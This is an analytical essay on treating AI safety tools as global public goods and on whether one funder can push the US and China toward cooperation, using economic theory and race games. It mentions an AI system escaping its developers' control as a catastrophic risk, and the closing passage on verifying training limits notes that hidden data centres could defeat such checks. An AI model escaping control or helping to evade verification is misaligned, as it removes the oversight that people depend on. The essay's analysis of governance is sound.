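# Global Public Goods for AI Governance: Can a Good Paid For by One Party Move Great Powers Toward Cooperation?

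## What is a global public good, and which parts of AI governance are global public goods?

A global public good benefits every country, cannot be withheld from any of them, and is not used up as more countries use it. A stable climate is the usual example, and the eradication of a disease is another. In the past few years, scientists, diplomats and governments have begun to apply the term to artificial intelligence, mostly to safety work such as software for testing AI models, public records of accidents, and methods of checking whether a country is complying with an agreement. Much of this work costs little compared with building advanced AI, so one government or donor could pay for a large share of it alone. Whether such a payment could bring rival powers, above all the United States and China, closer to cooperation on AI depends first on what kind of good the money buys.

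### Four kinds of good

Economists define a public good as one that is both non-rival and non-excludable. A good is non-rival if one person's use of it takes nothing from another's. A symphony is non-rival, but a grain of rice is not, since only one person can eat it. A good is non-excludable if people cannot be kept from using it. A landowner can fence people out of a field, but a householder who pays for a street light cannot stop the neighbours from seeing by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces the first criterion to Paul Samuelson in 1954 and the second to Richard Musgrave in 1959. The definition does not depend on who supplies the good, so a company can produce a public good and a government can provide private ones.

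Together the tests give four kinds of good, and AI has examples of each.

| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: an hour of computing time on an AI chip | Club good: an AI model's hacking skills, open only to chosen testers |
| **Non-excludable** | Common resource: published test questions, which lose their value once developers train models on them | Public good: a published paper on AI safety |

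Access to the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities of OpenAI's Astra model is a real example of a club good. OpenAI planned to release the model broadly in September 2026 but to limit those capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A public test for AI models is a common resource, rather like a fishery. Anyone can download the questions, but once a model has seen the answers in training, a high score no longer measures skill and the test becomes less useful to everyone.

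Goods can also move from one category to another. Radio broadcasts were a public good when any receiver could pick them up, but digital technology has since made them excludable. Whether a good is excludable depends on technology and law, and often on the owner's choice.

### Free-riding

Free-riding means using a shared good while leaving its cost to others. Suppose that countries A and B would each gain 100 from a good that costs 150. Their joint gain of 200 exceeds the cost, so the good is worth making. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If A pays alone, A loses 50 and B gains the full 100. (The figures come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where the parties are two people who want a radio station.)

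| A's gain, then B's | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 25, 25 | −50, 100 |
| **A does not pay** | 100, −50 | 0, 0 |

If A pays, B gets 100 by keeping its money and only 25 by contributing. If A does not pay, B gets nothing by keeping its money and loses 50 by contributing. B therefore keeps its money either way. A reasons the same way, so neither provides the good, although both would have preferred to share its cost. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

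If A values the good at 200 instead of 100, it gains 50 even after paying the full cost, so it has reason to provide the good alone. B's figures have not changed, so B still contributes nothing. A rich and willing funder can therefore supply the good without changing anyone else's choice.

Companies face much the same problem. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that a developer bears the full cost of a safety measure while much of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers. A firm that counts only its own gain will therefore spend too little on safety. John Stuart Mill similarly argued in 1848 that nobody would build a lighthouse for profit, because nobody could make passing ships pay a toll, so the state had to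 raise the money through a levy.

No such levy exists between countries. *Global Public Goods, transnational public goods* (Ress 2013) collects definitions from economists and international bodies. The economist William Nordhaus describes global public goods as those for which no market or government has both the political means and the right incentives to bring about an efficient result.

### The outcome and the tools

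The World Health Organization, in another definition that Ress collected, separates "final" public goods from "intermediate" ones. Final goods are outcomes, such as the eradication of polio. Intermediate goods help bring about those outcomes. The International Health Regulations, for example, limit the spread of disease across borders.

In AI, the final good is a low risk of catastrophe, which is clearly both non-excludable and non-rival. A pathogen designed with a model's help would not stop at a border, and neither would an AI system that had escaped its developers' control. When one country becomes safer from such threats, it does not make its neighbours less safe. The tools for reducing the risk are more mixed. Blomquist and colleagues make the same distinction between a core good and the means of providing it, and they warn that the means may be rival or excludable even where the core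 good is neither.

Money buys only the tools, while the outcome depends on how the leading developers and the states behind them behave. It may depend on the least careful of them, which would make it what economists call a weakest-link good. Summation goods depend instead on the total of contributions, and best-shot goods on the largest one. For developers and states, the difficult contribution is restraint, such as testing for longer or leaving a dangerous capability unbuilt, and no donor can do this on a rival's behalf. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, describes how countries benefit when others restrict dangerous capabilities but are tempted to keep their own development advantages.

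### Six tools

**Open evaluation software** is freely available code that runs an AI model through a set of tests and scores the results. It is a global public good because a laboratory in Beijing can download the code without affecting the copy in San Francisco, and its developer can recall neither copy. But the code needs test questions to be useful, and these become less useful over time. Some are also too sensitive to publish. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear skills involve national security information that could leak to a cooperating rival. A funder might well publish the software but withhold the questions that matter most, which would then be a club good.

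**A public scoreboard**, meaning a regularly updated comparison of states, companies or AI models, also qualifies as a global public good, since any number of people can read it. The data behind it is less secure, because a company can refuse access to its models and records. However, a company cannot opt out of being ranked, even if it comes last.

**An incident database** collects reports of AI failures and misuse. It is a public good because everyone can learn from the reports, but each report exposes the reporter to embarrassment or legal risk, so potential reporters have an incentive to free-ride on what others submit. Center for Data Innovation's *Enhancing International Collaboration To Improve Open-Source AI Safety and Security* (2024) recommends consistent reporting protocols across countries and suggests incentives for those who report. Without such measures, a donor could pay for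 an excellent database that receives few reports.

**Designs for verification hardware** are plans for devices, on AI chips or beside them, that would supply evidence of how the chips' owners use them. Verification means using evidence, rather than a party's word, to check whether it is keeping a commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the idea of a steam engine, which is a public good, from any particular steam engine, which is not. The same distinction applies here. Everyone can use a published design, but somebody still has to manufacture, install and guard each device, and a device in one data centre can't serve another at the same time.

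**Published safety research** comes closest to the textbook case, as scientific ideas generally do. But safety discoveries often improve capabilities too, because a more reliable model is more useful, to an army as well as a hospital. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". They think that testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms can be separated fairly cleanly from capabilities, but that technical alignment research (work on making models pursue what people intend) cannot. A state may therefore refuse to publish the safety work that matters most. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement from an international meeting of scientists, offers a more hopeful account of the work that can be separated, comparing it to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share while remaining competitors.

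**Open model weights** are the published numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model, and nobody can recall them once they are released, so they are a public good by the two tests. But they are equally available to criminals, which neither test takes into account. The OECD Development Centre's definition, again from Ress's collection, also requires that the good not harm any consumer, now or later. A model that helps someone build a weapon fails this condition. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), which assesses whether AI systems can qualify as open digital goods, makes the answer depend on which concept of a public good one adopts.

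All six tools depend on computing power and expert staff, which are both rival and excludable. They are rival because an hour on a chip or a week of a specialist's time spent on one project can't be spent on another. As for excludability, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes export controls and technological blockades, and criticises states for politicising the sharing of computing resources. A donor can give software to the world once, but computing time costs money for every user, and the donor can stop paying. A country might therefore have every open tool available but lack the machines and people to do much with them.

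### Withholding a non-rival good

The owner of a non-rival good can still exclude others from using it. *What is a global public good?* (2010), an overview in the magazine The Broker, classifies inventions as non-rival but excludable, and separately lists goods that are public only because someone keeps or makes them public.

Any number of people can hold knowledge of a cryptographic weakness at once, so whether it is a public good or a club good depends on whether its holders restrict access to it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) made such knowledge a public good by describing two attacks that researchers had found with one of its models, neither of which affected any system in use. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found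 weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies kept this knowledge a club good by reporting it to the US government, restricting access to the findings and declining to publish their methods.

The method that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December may not stay exclusive for long. The companies noted that American laboratories are not the only ones, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Secrecy excludes rivals only until they find the method themselves. From the same research, the companies gave everyone a warning and advice to move to newer standards based on different mathematics. They decided what to publish and what to withhold in close consultation with one government.

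### How the term entered AI safety

Outside economics, people use "global public good" more loosely. In *Global public goods for health*, Moon, Røttingen and Frenk note that it sometimes means anything good for the global public, but they keep to the technical definition for clarity. Chinese diplomats use their own phrase, "international public good".

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West, adopted the term early. IDAIS (2023) called AI safety a global public good that deserved public and private investment, with advances shared widely. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton took part in the group's September 2024 meeting in Venice, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The meeting produced IDAIS's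 *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which argues that states must recognise AI safety as a global public good because the risks from AI are global. The statement never defines the term, and its argument applies much better to safety as an outcome than to the tools for achieving it.

The scientists asked states to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation separate from their wider competition. They proposed agreements on emergency preparedness, a requirement that developers make a strong case for a model's safety before deploying it, and independent research into verification. To enforce common standards, they suggested making market access conditional on compliance. This works because markets are excludable, whereas access to a public good can't be withheld from those who don't comply. They also wanted a wide range of governments and philanthropists to fund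 the verification research to keep it independent, a protection that a good paid for by a single party starts without.

Blomquist and colleagues, who include scholars at Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, use the term more carefully. They read the Venice statement as treating safety protocols and verification methods as non-rival and non-excludable in themselves, though its wording doesn't go that far. Their own account has three layers. The technical layer consists of safe and reliable AI systems and the tools for testing them. The knowledge layer consists of scientific understanding, and the paper leaves open whether this is a public good in its own right or a means to safety. The institutional layer consists of governance frameworks, good practices and incident-response procedures. Any country can copy these, but the trained people who make them work are scarce.

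The paper raises the concern that calling AI safety a global public good could weaken responsibility for it. A few companies and states build the most advanced systems, and people reasonably look to them to make those systems safe. If the duty can seem to belong to everyone, the leading developers may feel it less. This is a fair objection to careless use of the term but not to the term itself, which defines who benefits and leaves open who created the danger and who should pay. The UN climate convention addresses the same difficulty through the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". A single funder still faces a practical problem, because a donor who pays for tests that a developer ought to run may only be relieving the developer of the expense.

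The tests would still be a public good in that case, and every country would have them, including those that had not changed their conduct. A funder cannot offer a true public good as a reward or withdraw it as a penalty, so it is a poor bargaining tool. It can influence a rival only by changing what the rival would give up by cooperating, or what the rival believes about the other side.

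## If one country pays, do the others contribute or free-ride?

One country's payment might move a rival toward cooperation by prompting it to pay too. Standard economic theory predicts instead that once one country has paid, the others will pay less. Experimental results are more encouraging in some settings, especially where the first payment gives others information they lacked.

### Why a state may pay alone

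Most shared goods can be provided in different amounts. An AI testing programme, for example, could cover five models or fifty. A country acting in its own interest spends until another dollar would bring it less than a dollar's worth of benefit, ignoring the benefits to other countries. Some countries gain so much that they will still pay for a large amount. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain from providing the good even at its full cost. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers may be in this position on AI safety. One of them might set and enforce safety standards for its own reasons, and other countries would benefit too.

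Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) argued in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that the member with the most to gain from a common defence pays more than its share. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. In the simplest version, Big Atlantis buys all the defence it wants, which is more than Little Atlantis would have bought for itself, so Little Atlantis spends nothing. They tested the prediction on figures for fourteen NATO members in 1964, when the United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg spent 1.7 percent. Members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share on defence. The relationship was statistically significant but loose, with a rank correlation of 0.49, where 1 means that the two rankings match and 0 that they are unrelated.

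Portugal was one of the exceptions. It had the second-smallest economy of the fourteen but spent 7.7 percent on defence, the second-highest share. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that Portugal raised troops for a purely national aim, suppressing the independence movement in Angola, but may also have strengthened the alliance by doing so. Such national benefits reduce free-riding. Distrust between allies can also reduce it, because each keeps larger forces in case the others turn on it. Similarly, a government that builds its own AI testing institute because it doesn't trust foreign results might add to shared knowledge if it publishes its own.

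### A worked example

Suppose countries A and B both benefit from a shared good, and let G be total spending on it. Each country's payoff is a × ln(G) minus what it pays, where a measures how much the country values the good. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more slowly as G grows, so each unit of spending is worth less than the one before. An extra unit is worth about a/G. Let a be 8 for country A and 4 for country B.

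| Situation | A pays | B pays | Total | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| An outside donor gives 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 11.6 | 8.3 |
| A commits first | 0 | 4 | 4 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| Agreement, costs split in proportion to value | 8 | 4 | 12 | 11.9 | 5.9 |
| Agreement, A pays nearly everything | 11 | 1 | 12 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

If each country decides alone, A pays until the total reaches 8, where another unit would be worth to A exactly what it costs. That unit would be worth only half its cost to B, so B pays nothing. Together, the two countries value another unit at 12/G, where G is the total, so they would do best to continue until the total reaches 12.

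Both countries can gain from an agreement to reach 12, but only if A pays nearly all of it. A seemingly fair split, in proportion to the value each country gets, would leave B with 5.9, well below the 8.3 it gets by free-riding. B would accept the larger total only if it paid less than about 1.6, and A would pay at most about 11.2.

### What an outside gift displaces

Now suppose a foundation gives 3. A still wants a total of 8, so it cuts its own payment to 5. The gift saves A money but adds nothing to the good. When one party contributes more and others contribute less as a result, economists call it crowding out. In this example, the total does not rise until the gift exceeds 8, at which point the foundation is paying for everything.

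Warr (1983) proved a closely related result in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*. If income moves from one contributor to another, the total supply of the good stays the same, however much their tastes differ. Each contributor's spending on everything else depends only on prices and the total amount of the good, so adding up all the contributors' budgets gives an equation that includes total income but not its distribution. Each contributor's contribution rises or falls by exactly the amount of income they gain or lose.

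The theorem applies only to a single public good, and only when income is redistributed among existing contributors and none loses more than they were giving. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) showed that larger redistributions can change who contributes, and with it the total. Within those limits, the result is discouraging for common funds, because if A pays 3 into an international fund that spends the money on the same good, A can cut its direct spending by 3.

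Complete crowding out is an extreme case. The formula in the example assumes that A, now 3 richer, spends none of its savings on the good, but a real government might spend some. Laboratory results are fairly close to the theory. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* tested Warr's theorem and found that redistribution did not change the total, although individual players adjusted by less than the theory requires. Crowding out is much weaker in charity data. Abrams and Schmitz estimated in 1978 that an extra dollar of American government spending displaced 28 cents of private giving, and in 1989 Posnett and Sandler found no significant displacement across three hundred British charities.

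Andreoni (1990) argues in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* that people enjoy giving as well as the good their money buys, so someone else's donation does not fully replace their own. Finance ministries probably get little of this "warm glow", although a government may well value the prestige of running its own programme. A donor to AI safety should therefore expect governments to reduce their own spending in response more readily than charitable donors would.

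### Moving first

The order of payment matters too. Suppose A can commit before B decides, for instance by passing a multi-year budget that leaves the good out. If A commits to paying nothing, B's best response is to buy 4 for itself. A's payoff rises from 8.6 to 11.1, even though the supply of the good halves. Hal Varian showed in 1994 that, under standard assumptions, paying in sequence never produces more of the good than paying simultaneously and sometimes produces less. In the example, A would pay when moving first only if it valued the good more than about 2.7 times as much as B does. If B moves first, it pays nothing and A pays 8, the same as when they decide simultaneously.

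Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*, tested Varian's model on 192 participants at the University of Nottingham. The participants played in pairs, and each had 17 tokens to keep or place in a shared account. In the version closest to the example, the player who valued the good more moved first, and the theory predicted that this player would give nothing and the total would be 6. The actual total averaged 10.2, which was still well below the 14.3 that pairs reached when both players chose at the same time.

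The first players gave 7.7 tokens on average instead of nothing, partly because giving little was risky. Second players often punished very low payments by giving less than their own interest called for, so the first players gained nothing from going first. *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2010) reports that players avoid the harmful order when they can choose their own timing.

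A country might pay more than its own interest requires in the hope that others will follow. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, analysed this for two countries that share a pollution problem. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, summarises the result: when one country cuts its emissions further to set a good example, the other cuts less than it otherwise would. Total emissions therefore fall by less than the leader's extra cut, and in the worst case they rise.

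Emissions can rise if the countries negotiate afterwards, because the early cut changes what each country would lose if the talks failed. In the worked example, this weakens A's bargaining position. When A pays 8, B would give as much as 1.6 to bring the total to 12. If A has already paid 10 out of idealism, B would give at most 0.7 for the remaining 2. An AI power that makes its best concession before the talks start may have little left to trade.

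### Leaders and small groups

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger made the best-known case that the world needs a rich and willing payer. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he blamed the depth and length of the 1930s slump partly on the lack of a leader. Britain could no longer keep its markets open and lend to others in a crisis, and the United States was unwilling to. Political scientists developed this into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that a stable international order depends on one dominant state to supply its shared goods.

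The example gives the theory some support. If two equal countries that each value the good at 6 replaced A and B, their combined valuation would still be 12. But neither country would want a total above 6, so without an agreement the supply would fall from 8 to 6.

In 1985 the political scientist Duncan Snidal replied that a small group of states can supply shared goods without a dominant leader. Each member can see whether the others are paying and knows that its own refusal might end the arrangement. The two equal countries also have more to gain from a deal. If they split the cost evenly, agreeing on a total of 12 raises each country's payoff from 7.8 to 8.9. Country B, by contrast, did worse under a proportional split than by free-riding. Snidal also noted that a dominant state can force weaker ones to pay, so its leadership need not be generous.

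In AI, the United States and China look more like the two equal countries than like Big and Little Atlantis. If they fail to agree, they may therefore supply less than a single leader would, but each has more reason to seek an agreement.

### Totals, best efforts and weakest links

The analysis so far has assumed a summation good, in which every unit of spending counts equally. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared this case with best-shot goods, where only the largest contribution matters, and weakest-link goods, where only the smallest does. He illustrated the weakest-link case with an island where each resident builds a sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, however high the others are. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applied similar distinctions to global problems. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on total effort, while deflecting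 an asteroid depends on a single best effort. Eradicating smallpox depended on the last country to stop transmission.

The same countries, with the same valuations, behave very differently in the three cases.

| | Summation | Best-shot | Weakest-link |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without a gift** | A pays 8, B nothing | A pays 8, B nothing | Each pays at most 4 |
| **Level reached** | 8 | 8 | At most 4 |
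| **Use of an outside gift of 3** | Added to the total | Spent on a separate version | Added to B's payment of 4 |
| **Level after the gift** | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| **AI example** | Reports of AI accidents | A design for verification hardware | Protection of dangerous models from theft |

The level of a summation good is the total of all contributions, and a funder acting alone can raise it only by paying more than the others would have spent. Reports of AI accidents are roughly this kind of good, since each one adds a little to what everyone knows.

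One funder can supply a **best-shot** good alone. If a laboratory designs a reliable way to check what AI chips are doing, a second and worse design adds nothing. But a small gift can reduce the level provided. Suppose the donor's 3 pays for a modest version that A cannot build on. A can use that version for free, for a payoff of 8.8, or build its own at a cost of 8, for a payoff of 8.6. A narrowly prefers the free version, so the level falls from 8 to 3. If A can extend the donor's work, contributions add up as in the summation case, and the level stays at 8. This is a good reason to release evaluation software in a form that others can improve, and for a funder either to pay for the full version or to leave it to someone who will.

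With a weakest-link good, A gains nothing by spending more than 4, because B will not go beyond that. Both may well settle lower, since neither country benefits from being ahead of the other. If a donor adds 3 to B's payment, B reaches 7, and A then finds it worthwhile to go up to 7 as well. The gift draws another 3 from A, which is the opposite of crowding out. It fails if B cuts its own payment from 4 to 1, so the donor has to make sure that the money adds to B's effort rather than replacing it.

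American payments to secure Soviet nuclear weapons followed weakest-link logic. In AI, a thief who wants a dangerous model will look for the developer with the poorest security. A funder could pay to improve that developer's security, if the developer gave it access.

### Evidence that others follow

Charitable fundraisers often announce a large early gift, hoping to attract more. John List and David Lucking-Reiley tested this in 2002 with letters to 3,000 households on behalf of a university campaign. The letters gave different households different figures for the share of the needed money that the university had already secured. Raising the stated share from 10 to 67 percent increased donations nearly sixfold.

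This is the strongest evidence that paying first brings in others, which could happen for several reasons. A large early gift makes the campaign more likely to reach its goal, so a later donor runs less risk of wasting money. It may also suggest that someone well informed has judged the project worthwhile. Or people may want to do their part once somebody else has.

Laboratory experiments can separate these motives, and the wish to reciprocate adds little on its own. Werner Güth and colleagues (2007) studied groups in which one member contributed before the rest. Gächter and colleagues describe the resulting rise in total contributions as marginal. Giving the leader power to exclude members from the group had a stronger effect, but nobody can be excluded from a true public good. In a follow-up, Levati and colleagues found that even the small gain disappeared when players had unequal resources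 and did not know the extent of the inequality.

Jan Potters, Martin Sefton and Lise Vesterlund (2007) tested how players' information affects contributions. Participants played in pairs and chose whether to put money into a shared investment. When both players knew what the investment would return, followers often copied the leader, who chose first, but total contributions were not significantly higher than when the players chose at the same time. When only the leader knew the return, having the leader choose first did increase contributions. The investment was sometimes worthless, so a leader's contribution gave the follower a reason to think it was worth having.

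Brandt (2003) reached a similar conclusion about pollution. If only one country knows that cutting emissions is cheap, and costs are similar everywhere, a large early cut can persuade others to cut more. Brandt (2013) found that a credible early step can also persuade others by revealing that the damage from pollution is high. These results don't contradict Hoel's, because the countries in his model had nothing to learn from each other's actions. But Brandt (2003) also points out that the country that moves first is likely to be the one that expects the strongest response from others, and so the one most likely to be disappointed.

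An AI power might run thorough safety tests on its most advanced models and publish the cost, which would show a rival that testing is affordable. Or it might accept a costly delay to its programme, which would show that it takes the danger seriously. The payment matters when the rival would not believe a statement alone. If the rival can check the facts, it can learn them from a published paper and still contribute nothing.

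### Why states may behave differently

The students and charitable households in these experiments differ from rival governments in ways that mostly make cooperation easier. The donors in the university campaign had no reason to want one another to fail, and the NATO members that Olson and Zeckhauser studied shared an enemy. A government may refuse a project that would benefit both itself and its rival because the rival would gain more.

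Early payments are also less informative between rivals. A household might reasonably treat a large first gift as a sign that a project is good, because the donor also wants the project to succeed. States have more reason to mislead each other. Brandt points out that in Hoel's setting a country would like others to believe its costs are high, so that they do more of the work. Similarly, a government might suspect that its rival is exaggerating an AI danger to slow it down.

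Governments also have more at stake than the participants in the Nottingham experiment, who earned £12.69 on average and gave up a small part of that if they punished a mean partner. A government that refused to support a useful safety measure because its rival had paid too little would leave its own citizens less safe. And governments answer to legislatures, which may object to paying for something a foreign power already provides.

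States have one advantage over the Nottingham participants in sustaining cooperation, because they are few and deal with each other for decades, whereas the participants changed partners every round. A government that free-rides today may need its rival's help on something else next year.

### Getting others to pay

The terms of a payment can matter more than its size. Suppose the foundation offers to add 1 for every 2 that A pays, instead of making a flat gift. A still pays 8, the foundation adds 4, and the total reaches 12. A flat gift of 4 would leave the total at 8. Matching works because it makes each unit of the good cheaper for A, whereas a flat gift replaces some of what A was going to buy. A's payment stays at exactly 8 because of the logarithm, and with other formulas it could rise or fall. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles 2020), a review of the research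 on private provision, reports a more general finding by Liu that small matching grants make everyone better off if everyone already contributes. They may also do so when some people give nothing.

Olson and Zeckhauser suggested that allies share the cost of each additional unit in proportion to its value to them. If A pays two-thirds of the cost of every unit and B pays one-third, both countries want a total of 12 units. But B would rather free-ride on the 8 units that A provides, and will agree to share the cost only if it believes that A would otherwise pay for much less. A cannot easily persuade B of this, because B knows how much A wants the good.

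A conditional pledge avoids the problem. A promises to pay 11 if B pays 1, and otherwise to pay 8. B gains by accepting, and the threat to pay only 8 is credible because A would do that anyway. The promise to pay 11 must be binding, because once B had paid 1, A would prefer to pay only 7. Charities can use the same principle by offering refunds if a campaign falls short. In List and Lucking-Reiley's experiment, offering refunds increased donations by about 20 percent.

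Thresholds help for a related reason. If a project goes ahead only once it has enough money, the last contributors know that their payment will decide whether it happens. Gächter and colleagues cite experiments by Erev and Rapoport and by Coats and colleagues in which groups reached such thresholds more often when members paid in turn. Some treaties use thresholds too. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only after 55 countries ratified it, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It came into force in 2005 without the United States. When a threshold can be met without a major power, that power can't block the treaty but can still stay out of it.

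Matching offers and thresholds bring in money from others only if the funder is prepared to withhold its own, which is difficult when it badly wants the good to exist. But the funder may not need the others' money. If a Chinese laboratory uses a free American test and finds a flaw that could have caused an accident in both countries, the United States has received part of what it paid for. Asking the laboratory to share the cost might only discourage it from running the test.

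## How can a shared good make an AI race safer, and how can it make it worse?

A shared good may change a rival's behavior even if the rival never pays for it. To make an AI race safer, the good has to make holding back more attractive relative to racing to build advanced AI. A good that benefits both sides equally whatever they do changes neither side's choice, and some well-meant goods make racing more attractive.

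### A race in numbers

Suppose powers A and B each choose between racing and restraint, which here means testing models thoroughly and leaving the most dangerous ones unbuilt.

| A's payoff, then B's | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the free-riding problem, but here each side is deciding how to build AI rather than whether to pay for something. *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) traces the game to work in the 1950s at RAND, an American policy institute.

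If a donor gives the world a tool that finds software faults, and the tool is worth 1 to each side, every number in the table rises by 1. Racing still beats restraint by 1 if the rival holds back and by 2 if the rival races, so both sides keep racing, though each is a little better off.

### Early detection

A way to detect a race early would change the payoffs. If B finds out in time that A is racing, B can restart its own programme before A's lead becomes decisive. Suppose the payoff for racing against a restrained rival then falls from 5 to 3, and the restrained side's payoff rises from 0 to 1.

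| A's payoff, then B's | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side now does best by matching the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. A state in a stag hunt has reason to race only if it doubts that its rival will hold back, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it has reason to race even if it trusts its rival completely.

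Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is then worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to A, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 1/2. This is the required trust, the lowest probability of the other side's cooperation at which cooperating is a state's best choice. It equals what a state loses by holding back alone (here 2 − 1 = 1) divided by the sum of that loss and what it gains by holding back when the other side does too (here 4 − 3 = 1).

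If detection only cut the payoff for racing against a restrained rival from 5 to 3, mutual restraint would be stable, but each side would need to be at least 2/3 confident that the other would show restraint. If detection only raised the restrained side's payoff against a racer from 0 to 1, the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma, because racing against a restrained rival would still yield 5. A good that only reduces the victim's loss from cheating therefore isn't enough to make mutual restraint stable.

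A real tool would also miss some cheating. If it catches a racer in time with probability q, and the original payoffs apply when it doesn't, the required trust is (2 − q)/(1 + q).

| Chance of catching a racer in time | Required trust |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | Racing pays even against a trusted rival |
| 75% | 71% |
| 90% | 58% |
| 100% | 50% |

False alarms also make restraint less attractive. If a detector caught all cheating but had a one-in-ten chance of wrongly sending both sides back to racing, mutual restraint would be worth 3.8 instead of 4, and required trust would rise to 56 percent. The figures depend on invented payoffs, but in any prisoner's dilemma of this kind, detection changes nothing below some level of reliability.

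### Other ways to change the choice

A good can also reduce what a developer gives up by showing restraint. Automated testing, for example, might shorten the delay that a careful developer accepts. Adding 0.5 to both restraint payoffs in the original game raises them to 4.5 and 0.5, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. Adding 1.5 raises them to 5.5 and 1.5, which makes mutual restraint stable with required trust of 1/2. In general, a subsidy of x has no effect on either side's choice until x exceeds 1. Between 1 and 2, required trust is 2 − x. Above 2, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. A donor who supplied a third of what was needed might therefore see no change and wrongly conclude that the approach had failed.

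Shared evidence of danger can lower the payoffs from racing. Suppose published experiments convince both governments that a race by either side creates a risk that lowers everyone's payoff by 2. The payoff from racing against a restrained rival falls from 5 to 3, mutual racing from 2 to 0, and holding back alone from 0 to −2, since the restrained side would also suffer from an accident. The game becomes a stag hunt with required trust of 2/3. If the evidence convinces only A, it may achieve nothing. B still has reason to race whatever A does, and if A expects B to race, A would rather race and get 0 than hold back and get −2. This is a good reason to produce such evidence openly, with scientists whom both governments believe.

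Some technologies become worth using once enough others use them. Barrett (2006), in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies*, concluded that treaties promoting new technology generally do no better than treaties limiting emissions directly, except when the technology is a breakthrough whose value grows as more countries adopt it. Suppose adopting a common system for certifying AI models costs each of ten countries 3, and brings each adopter 1 for every country in the system, itself included. The first adopter loses 2. Once three countries have joined, a fourth gains 1 by joining, and each later one gains more. A funder that pays the first three to join can therefore bring in the other seven without paying them. *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (2012) calls a group like the first three a "tipping set".

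Certification might well work like this, especially if companies need it to sell abroad. Restraint is less likely to, because when nine countries stop building dangerous models, the tenth may have more to gain from building one.

A leading state can also trade knowledge for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both states can have reason to keep the pact without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of leading are high, this is true only if the gap between leader and laggard falls within certain ranges. The discoveries must be a club good, meaning that the leader can stop sharing them if the laggard cheats.

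### What AI verification would measure

Of all these routes, verification most directly affects the temptation to cheat. Seismic stations can detect an underground nuclear test in another country because the explosion shakes the ground. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing, so an AI verification system would have to combine several narrower measurements.

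Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues describe the main candidates in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* One tool might certify where a country's data centres are and what hardware they contain. Others might measure how much computing power a developer used to train a model, check whether the developer trained it on a particular set of data, or confirm that an auditor reported a test result accurately. These tools all check a claim that somebody has already made, whereas evaluation looks for abilities that even the developer may not know about.

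To police a limit on training, the parties would need several of these checks at once. They would have to confirm that the list of data centres was complete, count the chips, record the computing power used, and match the total to declared projects. A hidden data centre would defeat the system. Better algorithms would also defeat it, though more slowly, because they let a developer build a stronger model with the same computing power.

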